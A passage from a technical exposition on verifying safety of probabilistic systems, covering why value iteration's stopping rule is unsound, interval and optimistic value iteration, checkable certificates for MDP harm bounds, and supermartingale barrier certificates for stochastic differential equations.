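Linear programming improved when the models were better prepared, but it still usually did worse than the other methods. With exact fractions, policy iteration was much better than linear programming and solved up to 50 benchmarks, even without a good initial policy. Value iteration is therefore a sensible default for speed, but an engineer who needs a proof cannot accept five or seven wrong answers out of 80.

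### Why the usual stopping rule is unsound

Value iteration gets ever closer to the true values but in general never reaches them, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. It usually stops when no value changes by more than a small tolerance, often $10^{-6}$, from one round to the next. The result can still be wrong by almost any amount, though users naturally assume it is within about $10^{-6}$ of the truth.

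Suppose that at each step a machine stays as it is with probability $1 - 10^{-6}$, and otherwise ends in harm or shuts down safely, with equal probability. One of the two must eventually happen, so the true probability of harm is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and after one round the value is $5 \times 10^{-7}$. That change is smaller than the tolerance, so the program stops and reports this value as the probability of harm, which is a million times too low.

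Some programs stop when the ratio of the change to the value falls below $10^{-6}$. On this machine they would stop after about 693,000 rounds with a value of 0.25, still only half the true probability.

The rule fails because the size of one change does not show how many more changes will follow. Here each change is $1 - 10^{-6}$ times the one before, so the changes shrink extremely slowly and together add up to 0.5. A smaller tolerance would help, but choosing one small enough requires knowing how slowly the model converges. The error is also in the dangerous direction, because value iteration from 0 always underestimates the probability of harm. Models of rare accidents may well contain states like this one, in which almost nothing happens for a very long time.

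Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, found the same error in real tools. They gave PRISM and Storm a small MDP whose true maximum probability is 0.75. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, both returned 0.7248. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, explain that tools had long presented such results as definitive because value iteration converges quickly on most models. Researchers first showed the problem on artificial examples and later found it in practical case studies.

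Hartmanns and colleagues also tested value iteration on 200 models from a runtime monitoring application, which estimates the risk of letting a system continue to operate. It was wrong on many of them. Linear programming can also be wrong, because its solvers have their own tolerances. In an artificial model with two long chains of states, the correct maximum probability is 2/3, but all nine solvers that used ordinary computer arithmetic returned about 1/2 once the chains were long enough. For some solvers, 19 states were enough.

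### Adding an upper bound

*Interval iteration* runs value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The true value always lies between the two results, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. For the robot's normal state, the bounds on the lowest harm probability are:

| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
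| 4 | 0.00525 | 0.0055 |

After four rounds the upper bound is 0.55%, which already proves that some policy meets the 0.6% threshold. For the slow machine, the bounds after one round are 0.0000005 and 0.9999995, and the wide gap makes it clear that the lower bound isn't the answer. But narrowing the result to within $10^{-6}$ of the truth takes about 13 million rounds. PRISM and Storm needed roughly 300,000 rounds of interval iteration on the example for which they had returned 0.7248.

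The upper bound can also fail to converge to the true probability. Suppose the robot can wait in the normal state, and we want the highest probability of harm. The equation becomes $x_n = \max(x_n,\ 0.1\,x_d)$, which $x_n = 1$ satisfies, so an upper bound that starts at 1 never falls. Programs avoid this by finding every set of states in which a policy could stay forever and merging each set into one state that keeps only the actions leading out of the set.

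*Sound value iteration*, which Quatmann and Katoen introduced, needs no starting guess for the upper bound. For a Markov chain, let $h_k(s)$ be the probability of harm within $k$ steps from state $s$, and $r_k(s)$ the probability that the outcome is still undecided after $k$ steps. Let $m$ be the highest harm probability of any undecided state, and suppose state $s$ has it. A run from $s$ either reaches harm within $k$ steps or is still in an undecided state, whose harm probability is at most $m$. So

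$$m \le h_k(s) + r_k(s)\,m, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m \le \frac{h_k(s)}{1 - r_k(s)} .$$

The state with the highest harm probability is unknown, so the program uses the largest such fraction over all undecided states as the upper bound on $m$. The smallest fraction gives a lower bound in the same way. The slow machine has only one undecided state, and its fraction after one step is $5\times10^{-7}/10^{-6} = 0.5$, so both bounds are already exact. The method also extends to MDPs, and in Quatmann and Katoen's tests it was about 20% faster on average.

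*Optimistic value iteration* works because ordinary value iteration is usually close to the true values when it stops. The program adds a little to each value to guess an upper bound, then applies the Bellman equations to the guesses. If no value rises, the guesses are true upper bounds. If the check is inconclusive, the program keeps iterating. If the check fails, the program returns to ordinary value iteration with a smaller tolerance.

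After four rounds, the robot's values are 0.00525 for normal and 0.0525 for degraded. Adding 0.0005 to each gives 0.00575 and 0.053. Putting these into the equations gives 0.0053 and 0.052875. Both are lower, so the harm probability is at most 0.575%. For the slow machine, adding $10^{-6}$ to the first value gives $1.5\times10^{-6}$. The equation raises this to about $2\times10^{-6}$, so this guess doesn't prove a bound.

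These safeguards add little time on ordinary models. Volk and colleagues timed Storm on a board game with 22,469 states. Standard value iteration took 0.015 seconds, optimistic value iteration took 0.018 seconds, and policy iteration took 0.24 seconds.

In the tests by Hartmanns and colleagues, Storm's versions of interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration gave no wrong answers on the 80 benchmarks. The versions in mcsta gave 12, 13 and 2 wrong answers, respectively, which the researchers attribute at least partly to bugs in the code that merges sets of states. Bugs can make a program give wrong answers even when its algorithm is sound, which is one reason to check the results with certificates.

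### More complicated questions

*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) is a probabilistic temporal logic, the kind of language Ammann wants specifications written in. The formula `P<=0.006 [ F "harm" ]` means that the probability of ever reaching harm is at most 0.6%. Writing `F<=10` instead of `F` limits the claim to ten steps. With a label for the docked state, `P>=0.99 [ !"harm" U "docked" ]` means that the probability of the robot docking without first causing harm is at least 99%. In an MDP, such a formula usually has to hold for every policy. The robot's MDP fails the 0.6% formula because some policies press on, but the Markov chain that results from always repairing satisfies it.

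Formulas can also contain other formulas. An engineer might require that the robot has at most a 15% chance of ever reaching a state from which the risk of harm is above 5%. The program evaluates the inner formula first, as *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes. It finds the states with a risk above 5%, which are "degraded" and "harm" if the robot always repairs. It then computes the probability of reaching either of them from "normal", which is 10%, so the requirement holds. With interval iteration, the program can determine whether a state's risk is above 5% only if the state's whole interval lies on one side of 5%.

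Some requirements concern the order of many events, such as "after every low-battery warning, the robot recharges before its next delivery". For these, the program combines the model with an *automaton*, a small machine that records how much of the pattern has occurred so far, and computes the probability of reaching certain states in the combined model. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) reports that the complexity of checking PRISM's full logic, which includes such patterns, grows polynomially with the size of the MDP but doubly exponentially with the length of the formula that expresses the requirement.

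### Continuous time

In a continuous-time Markov chain, each possible jump from one state to another has a *rate*, the average number of such jumps per unit of time spent in the first state. Suppose a hospital has two power supplies, and we want to compute the probability of a blackout within 30 days. While both supplies work, failures occur at a combined rate of 0.02 per day. While one is broken, engineers repair it at a rate of 0.99 per day, and the other fails, causing a blackout, at a rate of 0.01 per day.

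*Uniformisation* turns this into a question about discrete steps by adding jumps from a state to itself until every state has the same total rate. With one supply broken, the total rate is already 0.99 + 0.01 = 1 per day. With both working, it is 0.02, so uniformisation adds self-jumps at a rate of 0.98. Jumps then occur once a day on average in every state. At each jump, a system with two working supplies loses one with probability 0.02, and a system with one working supply has a blackout with probability 0.01.

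The number of jumps in time $T$ now has a Poisson distribution that does not depend on the path the system takes. If $q$ is the common rate and $p_k$ is the probability of harm within $k$ jumps, then

$$\Pr(\text{harm by time } T) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-qT}\frac{(qT)^k}{k!}\,p_k .$$

Value iteration computes $p_k$ in $k$ rounds. In the example, $qT$ is 30, and the probability of more than 60 jumps is below one in a million. The program can therefore stop at $k = 60$ and add one in a million to the result to get an upper bound. The probability of a blackout is about 0.57%.

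The stopping point is safe here because the probability of the omitted terms is known in advance. The computation time depends mainly on the number of rounds, which grows with $qT$. If some events in a model happen every millisecond and the horizon is a year, $qT$ is about 30 billion. Models with actions are also harder in continuous time, because the best action can depend on exactly how much time is left.

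### State explosion

The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of parts in a model. Ten of the docking robots, each with four states, have $4^{10}$ joint states, about a million. Twenty robots have about 1.1 trillion, and a table with one eight-byte number per state would take up 8.8 terabytes.

The board game that Volk and colleagues use shows how the number of states grows in a real model file. Players try to empty four fruit trees before a raven arrives. Each tree holds between zero and four pieces of fruit, and the raven is between zero and five steps away, which makes $5^4 \times 6 = 3{,}750$ positions, all but one of which can occur. The game is still running in 3,120 of them, and each of these has six more states, one for each result of the die. The total is $3{,}749 + 6 \times 3{,}120 = 22{,}469$ states. With a fifth tree and an extra face on the die, the total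 would be 128,089.

Exploiting symmetry can make a model much smaller. If the twenty robots are interchangeable, the model only needs to record how many are in each of the four states, which leaves 1,771 possibilities. *Bisimulation minimisation* automatically merges states that have the same future behaviour. It removed 95% of the states of the board game. However, for almost all of the 80 benchmarks in the comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues, finding the states to merge took more time than analysing the smaller model saved. A modeller who notices the symmetry beforehand avoids this search and never has to build the large model.

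*Symbolic* methods keep all the states but store them compactly. A *decision diagram* is a kind of flowchart that tests one variable at a time, such as whether any apples are left, and stores repeated parts only once. For the board game, Volk and colleagues report that a diagram with 946 nodes represents all 44,954 transitions. How much space a diagram saves depends on how regular the data is. A table of harm probabilities may hold a different number for almost every state, and then its diagram can be as large as the table.

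*Partial exploration* leaves out states that the system is very unlikely to reach. Suppose each successful repair wears down a part, so the robot model also counts these repairs and has infinitely many states. From normal, the probability of becoming degraded and then returning to normal is at most $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ under any policy. The probability of five such returns is therefore at most $0.05^5$, or about 0.0000003. The program can stop exploring after the fifth return and count everything beyond it as harm. The resulting bound is still valid and is too high by at most $0.05^5$.

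Algorithms that use this idea often run simulations to find the likely states, then prove bounds for the part they have explored. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes earlier planning methods that also explored only a fraction of the states. Hartmanns and colleagues cite comparisons in which partial exploration sometimes made the calculation slower. This approach is most useful when a few states account for nearly all the probability, as with a robot that usually docks at the first attempt. If twenty robots move independently and each is equally likely to be in any of its states, no small part of the model contains most of the probability, so the algorithm can skip little of it.

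## Certificates for finite models and the programs that check them

When a model checker returns a harm probability of 0.53%, anyone who relies on it has to trust a large program or repeat the calculation. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes an alternative, the *certifying algorithm*, which returns a certificate with every output. The user then checks, by hand or with another program, that the certificate proves the output correct for the given input.

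An old example of a certificate comes from the extended version of Euclid's algorithm. Given 21 and 15, the algorithm returns their greatest common divisor, 3, and the equation $3\times 15-2\times 21=3$. Anyone can check that 3 divides both numbers. The equation shows that no larger number does, because any number that divides both 15 and 21 also divides the left side, and therefore divides 3.

Mehlhorn's slides *Certifying Algorithms* give an example in which "yes" and "no" answers need different evidence. The question is whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. The algorithm returns such a colouring if the answer is yes, and otherwise returns a closed loop with an odd number of points, around which two colours cannot alternate.

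Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues point out in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that users have to trust only the checker, which is usually much simpler than the algorithm whose results it checks. That makes it practical to prove the checker correct.

### What can go wrong in a model checker

Chatterjee and colleagues list four sources of error in model checkers:

- ordinary programming bugs
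- algorithms, optimisations and heuristics that are unsound without anyone having noticed, such as value iteration with its usual stopping rule
- rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic, the fast but inexact arithmetic that computers normally use
- errors in software from other suppliers, such as commercial linear programming solvers

Testing can easily miss such errors. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration contains an omission that affects only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. A sound certificate checker rejects a wrong result from any of the four sources if the checker has the right model.

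### A certificate for an upper bound

Suppose the docking robot always repairs when it is degraded, and someone proposes a table of upper bounds on its probability of eventual harm from each state. For each state, the checker calculates the expected bound after one step and confirms that it is no higher than the state's bound.

| State | Proposed bound | Expected value after one step |
|---|---|---|
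| Normal | 0.006 | 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006 |
| Degraded | 0.06 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.053 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Docked | 0 | 0 |

Every state passes, which proves that the probability of harm from the normal state is at most 0.6%. The true value is 1/190, or about 0.53%, so the table is valid but not exact.

The *Bellman operator* $B$ performs this calculation for a whole table $x$ at once. It substitutes the table's values into the right side of the Bellman equations and gives harm the value 1. A fixed policy has only one action per state, so the minimum in those equations has no effect. The table is a valid certificate if $Bx \le x$ in every state.

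The proof that this works is short. Let $h_k(s)$ be the probability of harm within $k$ steps from state $s$. For $k=0$ it is 1 in the harm state and 0 elsewhere, so it is no greater than $x$. Applying $B$ to $h_k$ gives $h_{k+1}$, and raising the values in a table never lowers the result of $B$. So if $h_k \le x$, then

$$h_{k+1} = B h_k \le B x \le x .$$

The probability of harm within any number of steps is therefore at most $x$, and so is the probability of eventual harm, which is the limit of $h_k$. Chatterjee and colleagues call this argument *fixed point induction*. It is based on a general theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski. Optimistic value iteration uses the same test to confirm its guesses.

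The degraded state passes the check with some margin. If new data showed that a repair leads to harm with probability 0.055 rather than 0.05, the expected value would rise to 0.058, still below 0.06. The same table would then certify the changed model, so nobody would have to search for a new table.

A table of correct upper bounds can still fail the test. If the value for the degraded state is raised to 0.07, every number is still a correct bound, but the normal state fails because 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007, which exceeds its value in the table. A rejection means only that this table doesn't prove the bound. A valid table exists for every true bound, since the exact probabilities always pass.

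If the robot can also press on in the degraded state, $B$ takes the minimum over the two actions. Pressing on has an expected value of 0.1 and repairing has 0.053. Since 0.053 is below the table's 0.06, the table proves that some policy keeps the risk within 0.6%. Choosing an action that passes in each state gives such a policy. To bound the risk for every policy, the checker uses the maximum instead, and the table fails because 0.1 is above 0.06. A table with 0.01 for normal and 0.1 for degraded passes for both actions, so no policy has a risk above 1%.

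### Lower bounds need more evidence

Reversing the inequality, to $x \le Bx$, does not prove a lower bound. Suppose a machine is switched off and stays off, so it never harms anyone. If the table gives this state a harm probability of 1, the expected value after one step is also 1, so the incorrect value satisfies the reversed inequality.

The table must therefore come with evidence that harm can happen. Chatterjee and colleagues use a *ranking function*, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. Harm has rank 0. Every other state with a finite rank must have a possible next state whose rank is at least one lower, and every state with a positive lower bound must have a finite rank. The machine's off state can only lead to itself, so its rank must be infinite and its lower bound must be 0.

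For the robot that always repairs, the following certificate proves that the probability of harm is at least 0.5%.

| State | Lower bound | Expected value after one step | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.005 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 2 |
| Degraded | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0525 | 1 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Docked | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

The ranks are enough to ensure that no lower bound is too high. If some were, consider a state where the bound exceeds the true probability by the most. Its excess is at most the average excess over the next states, and none of them has a larger excess, so they must all have the same one. The same is then true of their next states, and so on. Following the falling ranks therefore leads to a harm state with that same positive excess, which is impossible because the true probability there is 1 and the excess is zero.

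In an MDP, a lower bound on the *minimum* probability of harm must hold for every policy, so the ranks must fall in this way under every action. A lower bound on the *maximum* probability needs only one policy that is at least that dangerous, but that policy must pass both tests. Suppose the robot may also wait in the normal state, and the table gives "normal" the value 1. Waiting then passes the test on expected values, and driving passes the test on ranks because it can lead to harm. If the checker allowed a different action in each test, it would accept 1 as a lower bound on the maximum probability of harm, although the true maximum is 0.01.

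A certificate can avoid this problem by naming a *witness policy*, which the checker uses for both tests. Chatterjee and colleagues also describe a shorter certificate without the policy. For this certificate, the checker finds the actions that pass the test on expected values and uses only those to check the ranks. Here, waiting would be the only such action, and it never leads to a lower rank.

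### Harm relative to doing nothing

Proving a limit on how much harm a policy adds requires an upper-bound certificate for the risk under the policy and a lower-bound certificate for the risk of doing nothing, because an upper bound on the risk of doing nothing may be far above the true risk. Suppose one certificate proves that a power grid with an AI controller has at most a 2.3% chance of a blackout this winter, and another proves that the chance is at least 1.9% without the controller. The controller then adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the risk.

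Worst-case choices can make the comparison very loose. Suppose the controller halves the chance of a blackout, from 1% to 0.5% in a mild winter and from 4% to 2% in a harsh one. If the model leaves the type of winter open, the upper bound for the controller is 2%, from the harsh winter, and the lower bound for doing nothing is 1%, from the mild one. Subtracting them proves only that the controller raises the risk by at most one percentage point, although it lowers the risk in both winters.

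Including the type of winter in the starting state solves this. Each certificate then contains a separate bound for each type of winter, so the engineers can compare the same type with and without the controller. This doesn't work as easily if the environment's behavior is set later, in response to the controller's actions.

### Rounding errors

The checker that Chatterjee and colleagues built uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot make it accept a false bound. The program that searches for the certificate can also use exact fractions, in which case policy iteration returns the exact harm probabilities, which are themselves a certificate. But the fractions can become very long, so most model checkers use floating-point arithmetic.

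Once the program has merged the sets of states in which a policy can stay forever, interval iteration in exact arithmetic produces valid upper-bound certificates from the start. Rounding can make them invalid. Suppose a computer keeps only three decimal places, and the value is 0.053 for the degraded state and should be 0.0053 for the normal state. The computer rounds 0.0053 to 0.005, and the certificate fails because 0.1 × 0.053 is more than 0.005. A real computer keeps about 16 significant digits, so its errors are far smaller, but an exact checker still rejects a certificate that is wrong only in the last digit.

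*Safe rounding* always rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down. In the example, the normal state gets 0.006, which passes. Safe rounding can slow the calculation or stop the two bounds from meeting. It also doesn't guarantee a valid certificate, because Storm first converts the model's probabilities to the nearest floating-point numbers, and a number such as 0.1 has no exact binary form.

*Smoothing* moves each value only part of the way toward its new value:

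$$B_\gamma x = \gamma x + (1-\gamma)Bx, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.05$, a value that would drop from 0.06 to 0.053 drops to 0.05335 instead. The extra 0.00035 is a margin that can absorb rounding errors. Smoothing slows convergence, but it does not weaken the certificate, since subtracting $\gamma x$ from both sides of $B_\gamma x \le x$ and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives $Bx \le x$.

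### Certificates in practice

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and tested them on 447 benchmark instances, allowing each instance four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 900 seconds. They required the upper and lower bounds in every state to be within about one part in a million of each other. Proving that harm stays below a threshold may often be easier, because it needs only an upper bound, which can be much looser.

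All the certificates from exact policy iteration were valid, whereas ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid ones. Safe rounding and smoothing both helped, and the best floating-point version combined them, with $\gamma = 0.05$. This version and exact policy iteration each solved many instances that the other could not, and together they certified 396 of the 447.

Producing a certificate typically took at most twice as long as ordinary model checking with exact policy iteration, and about 1.5 to 4 times as long with the floating-point version. The verified checker usually took less than 30 seconds for about a million states. Parsing the files was a major bottleneck, so the more compact file format that the researchers plan to develop could make the checker considerably faster.

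The checker starts from a list of states and transitions, and nobody has verified the code that builds this list from a PRISM file or the code that parses it. If Storm misread the robot's 0.05 as 0.005, it would solve the wrong model and export that model to the checker. The certificate would be valid, but the bound would be about ten times too low for the real robot. Anyone who accepts such a certificate still has to trust the model builder or check its output in some other way.

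### Several requirements at once

An engineer may need one policy that satisfies several requirements, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.9 and having an error with probability at most 0.2. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) certify whether such a policy exists with *Farkas certificates*, which researchers had earlier developed for single requirements. Farkas' lemma states that either a system of linear inequalities has a solution, or some weighted sum of the inequalities is a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. A program can therefore check either answer by verifying the solution or the weights.

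If a suitable policy exists, the certificate can list how often the policy is expected to use each action in each state. For the robot that always repairs, these numbers are 20/19 for driving and 2/19 for repairing. The checker first confirms that they are consistent. The robot starts in the normal state once and returns after half of its repairs, and $1 + 0.5 \times 2/19 = 20/19$. One drive in ten leaves it degraded, and $0.1 \times 20/19 = 2/19$. The probability of docking is then

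$$0.9\times\frac{20}{19}+0.45\times\frac{2}{19}=\frac{189}{190},$$

so the robot meets a requirement to dock with probability at least 99%.

If no suitable policy exists, the certificate contains a weight for each requirement. Suppose a robot can deliver a sample to laboratory A or laboratory B, but not both, and the specification requires a probability of at least 0.6 for each. With a weight of 1 on each requirement, the weighted sum of the two probabilities is at most 1 under any policy, but meeting both requirements would take a sum of at least 1.2. If the required probability were only 0.5 for each laboratory, the robot could meet both requirements by choosing between them with equal probability. A policy may therefore have to randomise to meet several requirements, but it never has to do so to meet a single limit on the probability of harm.

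A Farkas certificate can also identify a small part of the model that is enough to prove a lower bound. In a model of a network protocol with 14,727 states, Baier and colleagues found such a part with about 90 states, or 0.6% of the total. When a design fails, an engineer can look for the cause in those states. Finding the smallest possible part is hard, and many of their searches ran out of time after five minutes.

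For a single limit on harm, fixed point certificates are usually more convenient. They bound the probability from every state, whereas the standard Farkas certificate covers only the initial state. They also work directly on any finite MDP, while some Farkas certificates first require merging the sets of states in which a policy can stay forever. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds on 72 instances and found that fixed point certificates were also faster to compute. But fixed point certificates cannot certify several requirements together.

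### Requirements without an end

The 2025 work also covers *ω-regular* requirements, which describe patterns over an infinite run, such as "after every low-battery warning, the robot eventually recharges". A program checks such a requirement by combining the MDP with an automaton that tracks the pattern. The system almost surely settles in an *end component*, a set of states where a policy can keep the system forever and can move it from any state to any other. Whether the requirement holds depends on which of these states the system keeps visiting.

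The certificate covers each stage of this argument. A checker can inspect the combined model one transition at a time, so that stage needs no extra evidence. To prove that a set of states is an end component, the certificate picks one state in the set and assigns two numbers to each of the others, one that falls along a path to the chosen state and one that rises along a path from it. A ranking function proves that no end component is larger than claimed. Further evidence shows which combinations of requirements each end component can satisfy, and a Farkas certificate bounds the probability of ending up in end components that can satisfy the required combinations.

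The size of the certificate grows exponentially with the number of requirements. Baier and colleagues prove that finding an end component that satisfies every requirement in a given set is NP-complete, so a short proof that none exists is unlikely in general. For about 88% of the 167 models tested, certifying the end components added less than 25% to the time needed to find them. Certifying whole queries often no more than doubled the running time, though a few queries took much longer.

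Many safety claims don't need this machinery. For example, if the robot must recharge within ten steps of each warning, the modeller can add a step counter and put every state with a missed deadline in the harm set. An ordinary upper-bound certificate is then enough.

### Verifying the solver instead

Kohlen and colleagues proved the solver itself correct, so its results need no certificate. They proved in Isabelle that interval iteration gives correct bounds. They then turned the algorithm step by step into a program in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code, and proved that each step preserved correctness. The final theorem is that one of the program's two tables lies below the true probabilities and the other lies above them.

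The program uses floating-point arithmetic with safe rounding. Each stored number is either a lower or an upper bound on the real number it represents, so the proof doesn't have to calculate every rounding error. The numbers must not be negative, because otherwise the product of two lower bounds may not be a lower bound on the product of the real numbers. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1.

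The bounds are correct however many rounds the program runs, so stopping early can make them loose but not wrong. The usual stopping rule in value iteration lacks this guarantee. Kohlen and colleagues proved that the bounds converge, but only for exact arithmetic, because rounding can leave a gap between them. In tests on 49 benchmark instances with between one million and 100 million states, the gap always fell below $10^{-6}$.

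The verified program was about as fast as the two unverified versions in mcsta, and it finished every instance within ten minutes. Runs with certificates in Storm usually timed out above ten million states, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Kohlen and colleagues had 128 GB of memory rather than 16 GB and timed only the iteration, not the construction of the model.

The new program still relies on unverified code in mcsta to read the model, build the list of states, convert the probabilities to floating-point numbers and merge end components. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least some of mcsta's wrong answers to the merging step. Researchers had already verified the algorithm that finds the end components, and Kohlen and colleagues planned to verify the merging next.

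A verified solver is attractive for large models, but improving its algorithm means revising the proof. With certificates, developers can change the solver, or replace it with a neural network, without changing the checker. Kohlen and colleagues note two drawbacks of certificates for interval iteration. The checker has to read the whole model, which may limit its speed, and it needs evidence that the end components have been merged correctly, since a table can otherwise pass without giving the true probabilities. This evidence matters for lower bounds, as in the example of the robot that can wait. The fixed point test for an upper bound on harm does not need it, so a checker can confirm in a single pass through the model that a policy stays below its threshold.

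## Supermartingale certificates for continuous states and continuous time

The certificate for the docking robot was a table with one upper bound per state, and the checker confirmed that the expected bound after one step was never above the current one. A heated room has infinitely many possible temperatures, too many to list in a table, so the certificate must be a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, call such certificates "locally checkable". A checker can show that $V$ is valid without examining whole runs, by considering only each state and what may happen immediately afterwards.

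### Ville's inequality

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected future value, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds its present value. A gambler's money is an example if every game is fair or favours the casino. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a supermartingale $M$ is never negative and starts at $M_0$, then for any level $b > 0$

$$\Pr(M \text{ ever reaches } b) \le \frac{M_0}{b}.$$

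A gambler who arrives with £10 and cannot borrow therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £1,000, whatever the betting strategy.

To prove the bound, suppose the gambler goes home on reaching £1,000 or at closing time, whichever comes first. This stopping rule cannot raise the expected final amount above £10. If $p$ is the probability of reaching £1,000, the successful evenings contribute at least $1{,}000p$ to that expected amount and the others contribute at least zero, so $1{,}000p \le 10$. This holds for any closing time, however late, so the bound also covers an unlimited horizon.

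The robot's table works for the same reason. The table's value for the robot's current state is a supermartingale that starts at 0.006 and equals 1 if harm occurs, so the probability of harm is at most 0.6%.

De la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show exactly how much the inequality gives away. In one of their examples, $M$ starts at 1 and moves once, to 4 with probability 0.1, to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.6. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of reaching 3 by 1/3, but the true probability is 0.1. The starting value of 1 splits into four parts:

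- 0.3 is the level 3 times the true probability.
- 0.1 is overshoot, because $M$ jumps to 4 when 3 would have been enough.
- 0.3 is the fall in the expected value, from 1 to 0.7.
- 0.3 is left on the path that stays at 1 and never reaches 3.

A good certificate keeps the last three parts small. A continuous path can't overshoot, so for SDEs the slack comes only from the expected fall and from value left on safe paths. De la Peña and colleagues are mainly interested in statistical tests, which use the same inequality to detect when a model's probabilities are wrong.

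### The barrier bound

In continuous time there is no "next step", so the checker looks at the expected rate of change of $V$. The *generator* $G$ computes this rate. For a one-dimensional SDE $dX = f\,dt + g\,dW$,

$$GV = \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + f\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} + \frac{1}{2}\,g^2\,\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2}.$$

The first two terms would also appear without noise. The third exists because noise raises the average of any function that curves upward. If $x$ moves from 0 to either 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the average of $x$ stays at 0, but the average of $x^2$ rises from 0 to 0.01. With several state variables, $f$ multiplies the gradient of $V$, and the third term becomes $\frac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(gg^{\top}\nabla^2 V)$, where $\nabla^2 V$ is the matrix of second derivatives.

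Suppose that $V$ is nonnegative, is at least $\gamma$ on the harm set, and satisfies $GV \le c$ everywhere outside the harm set, for some constant $c \ge 0$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{harm by time } T) \le \frac{V(x_0) + cT}{\gamma}.$$

To prove this, stop the process when it enters the harm set or at time $T$, whichever comes first, and call that moment $\tau$. *Dynkin's formula* gives the expected value of $V$ at that moment:

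$$\mathbb{E}[V(X_\tau)] = V(x_0) + \mathbb{E}\int_0^\tau GV(X_s)\,ds \le V(x_0) + cT .$$

Harmful runs have $V(X_\tau) \ge \gamma$ and the others have $V(X_\tau) \ge 0$, so the left side is at least $\gamma$ times the probability of harm. Dividing by $\gamma$ gives the bound.

Harold Kushner derived bounds of this type in the 1960s. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, turned them into a verification method that doesn't require computing the reachable states. If $c = 0$, $V$ is a supermartingale until harm occurs and the bound holds for an unlimited horizon. With constant noise, such a $V$ usually gives no useful bound, because harm eventually happens with probability 1. A positive $c$ allows $V$ to grow, but the bound then rises with $T$. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic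 Obstacles* (2026) gives the corresponding result in discrete time. If $V$ starts at no more than $\alpha$, is at least 1 on the harm set and rises by at most $\beta$ per step on average, then the probability of harm within $N$ steps is at most $\alpha + \beta N$.

The continuous-time proof needs some regularity:

- $V$ has continuous second derivatives in the state and a continuous first derivative in time. This excludes a neural network built from the common ReLU function, which has corners, but not one built from smooth functions such as tanh.
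- The functions $f$ and $g$ are locally Lipschitz, meaning that on any bounded region they change at a limited rate. The SDE then has exactly one solution from each starting point.
- The solution does not run off to infinity before $T$.
- The harm set contains its own boundary, so that $V$ is already at least $\gamma$ at the moment of entry.

The policy is part of $f$ and $g$, so a new policy changes $GV$. If the model does not specify a quantity exactly, such as a wind that can lie anywhere between two limits, the inequality has to hold for every value the quantity can take.

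### Two certificates for the same process

Consider $dX = -X\,dt + 0.1\,dW$, starting at 0. The drift pulls $X$ back toward 0, and the noise perturbs it randomly. Harm occurs if $|X|$ reaches 1 by the horizon $T = 10$.

For $V = x^2$, the first derivative is $2x$ and the second is 2, so

$$GV = -2x^2 + 0.01 \le 0.01 .$$

Here $V(0) = 0$, $c = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 1$, which gives a bound of $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$.

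For $V = e^{50x^2}$, the calculation gives

$$GV = (0.5 - 50x^2)\,e^{50x^2} \le 0.5 .$$

The maximum is at $x = 0$, because as $x$ moves away from 0 the bracket falls faster than the exponential rises. Now $V(0) = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = e^{50}$, so the bound is $6/e^{50}$, or about $10^{-21}$. Changing only the certificate has lowered the bound by a factor of about $10^{20}$.

The bound from $x^2$ is so loose for two reasons. First, it assumes the highest growth rate, 0.01, for all ten units of time, although the drift soon stops $x^2$ from growing. The expected value of $X^2$ never exceeds 0.005, so using the exact growth would have given a bound of 0.005. Second, nearly all of that 0.005 comes from ordinary paths that never come near 1. On those paths, the exponential is almost zero compared with its value on the harm set.

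Subtracting the smallest value of $V$ also improves the bound a little, from $6/e^{50}$ to about $5/e^{50}$, because the function $e^{50x^2} - 1$ has the same growth rate and starts at 0.

A bound of $10^{-21}$ covers only what is in the model. The chance that a motor jams or that somebody measured the noise wrongly is far larger, so in practice ordinary noise is not the main threat to this system.

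### Certificates that depend on time

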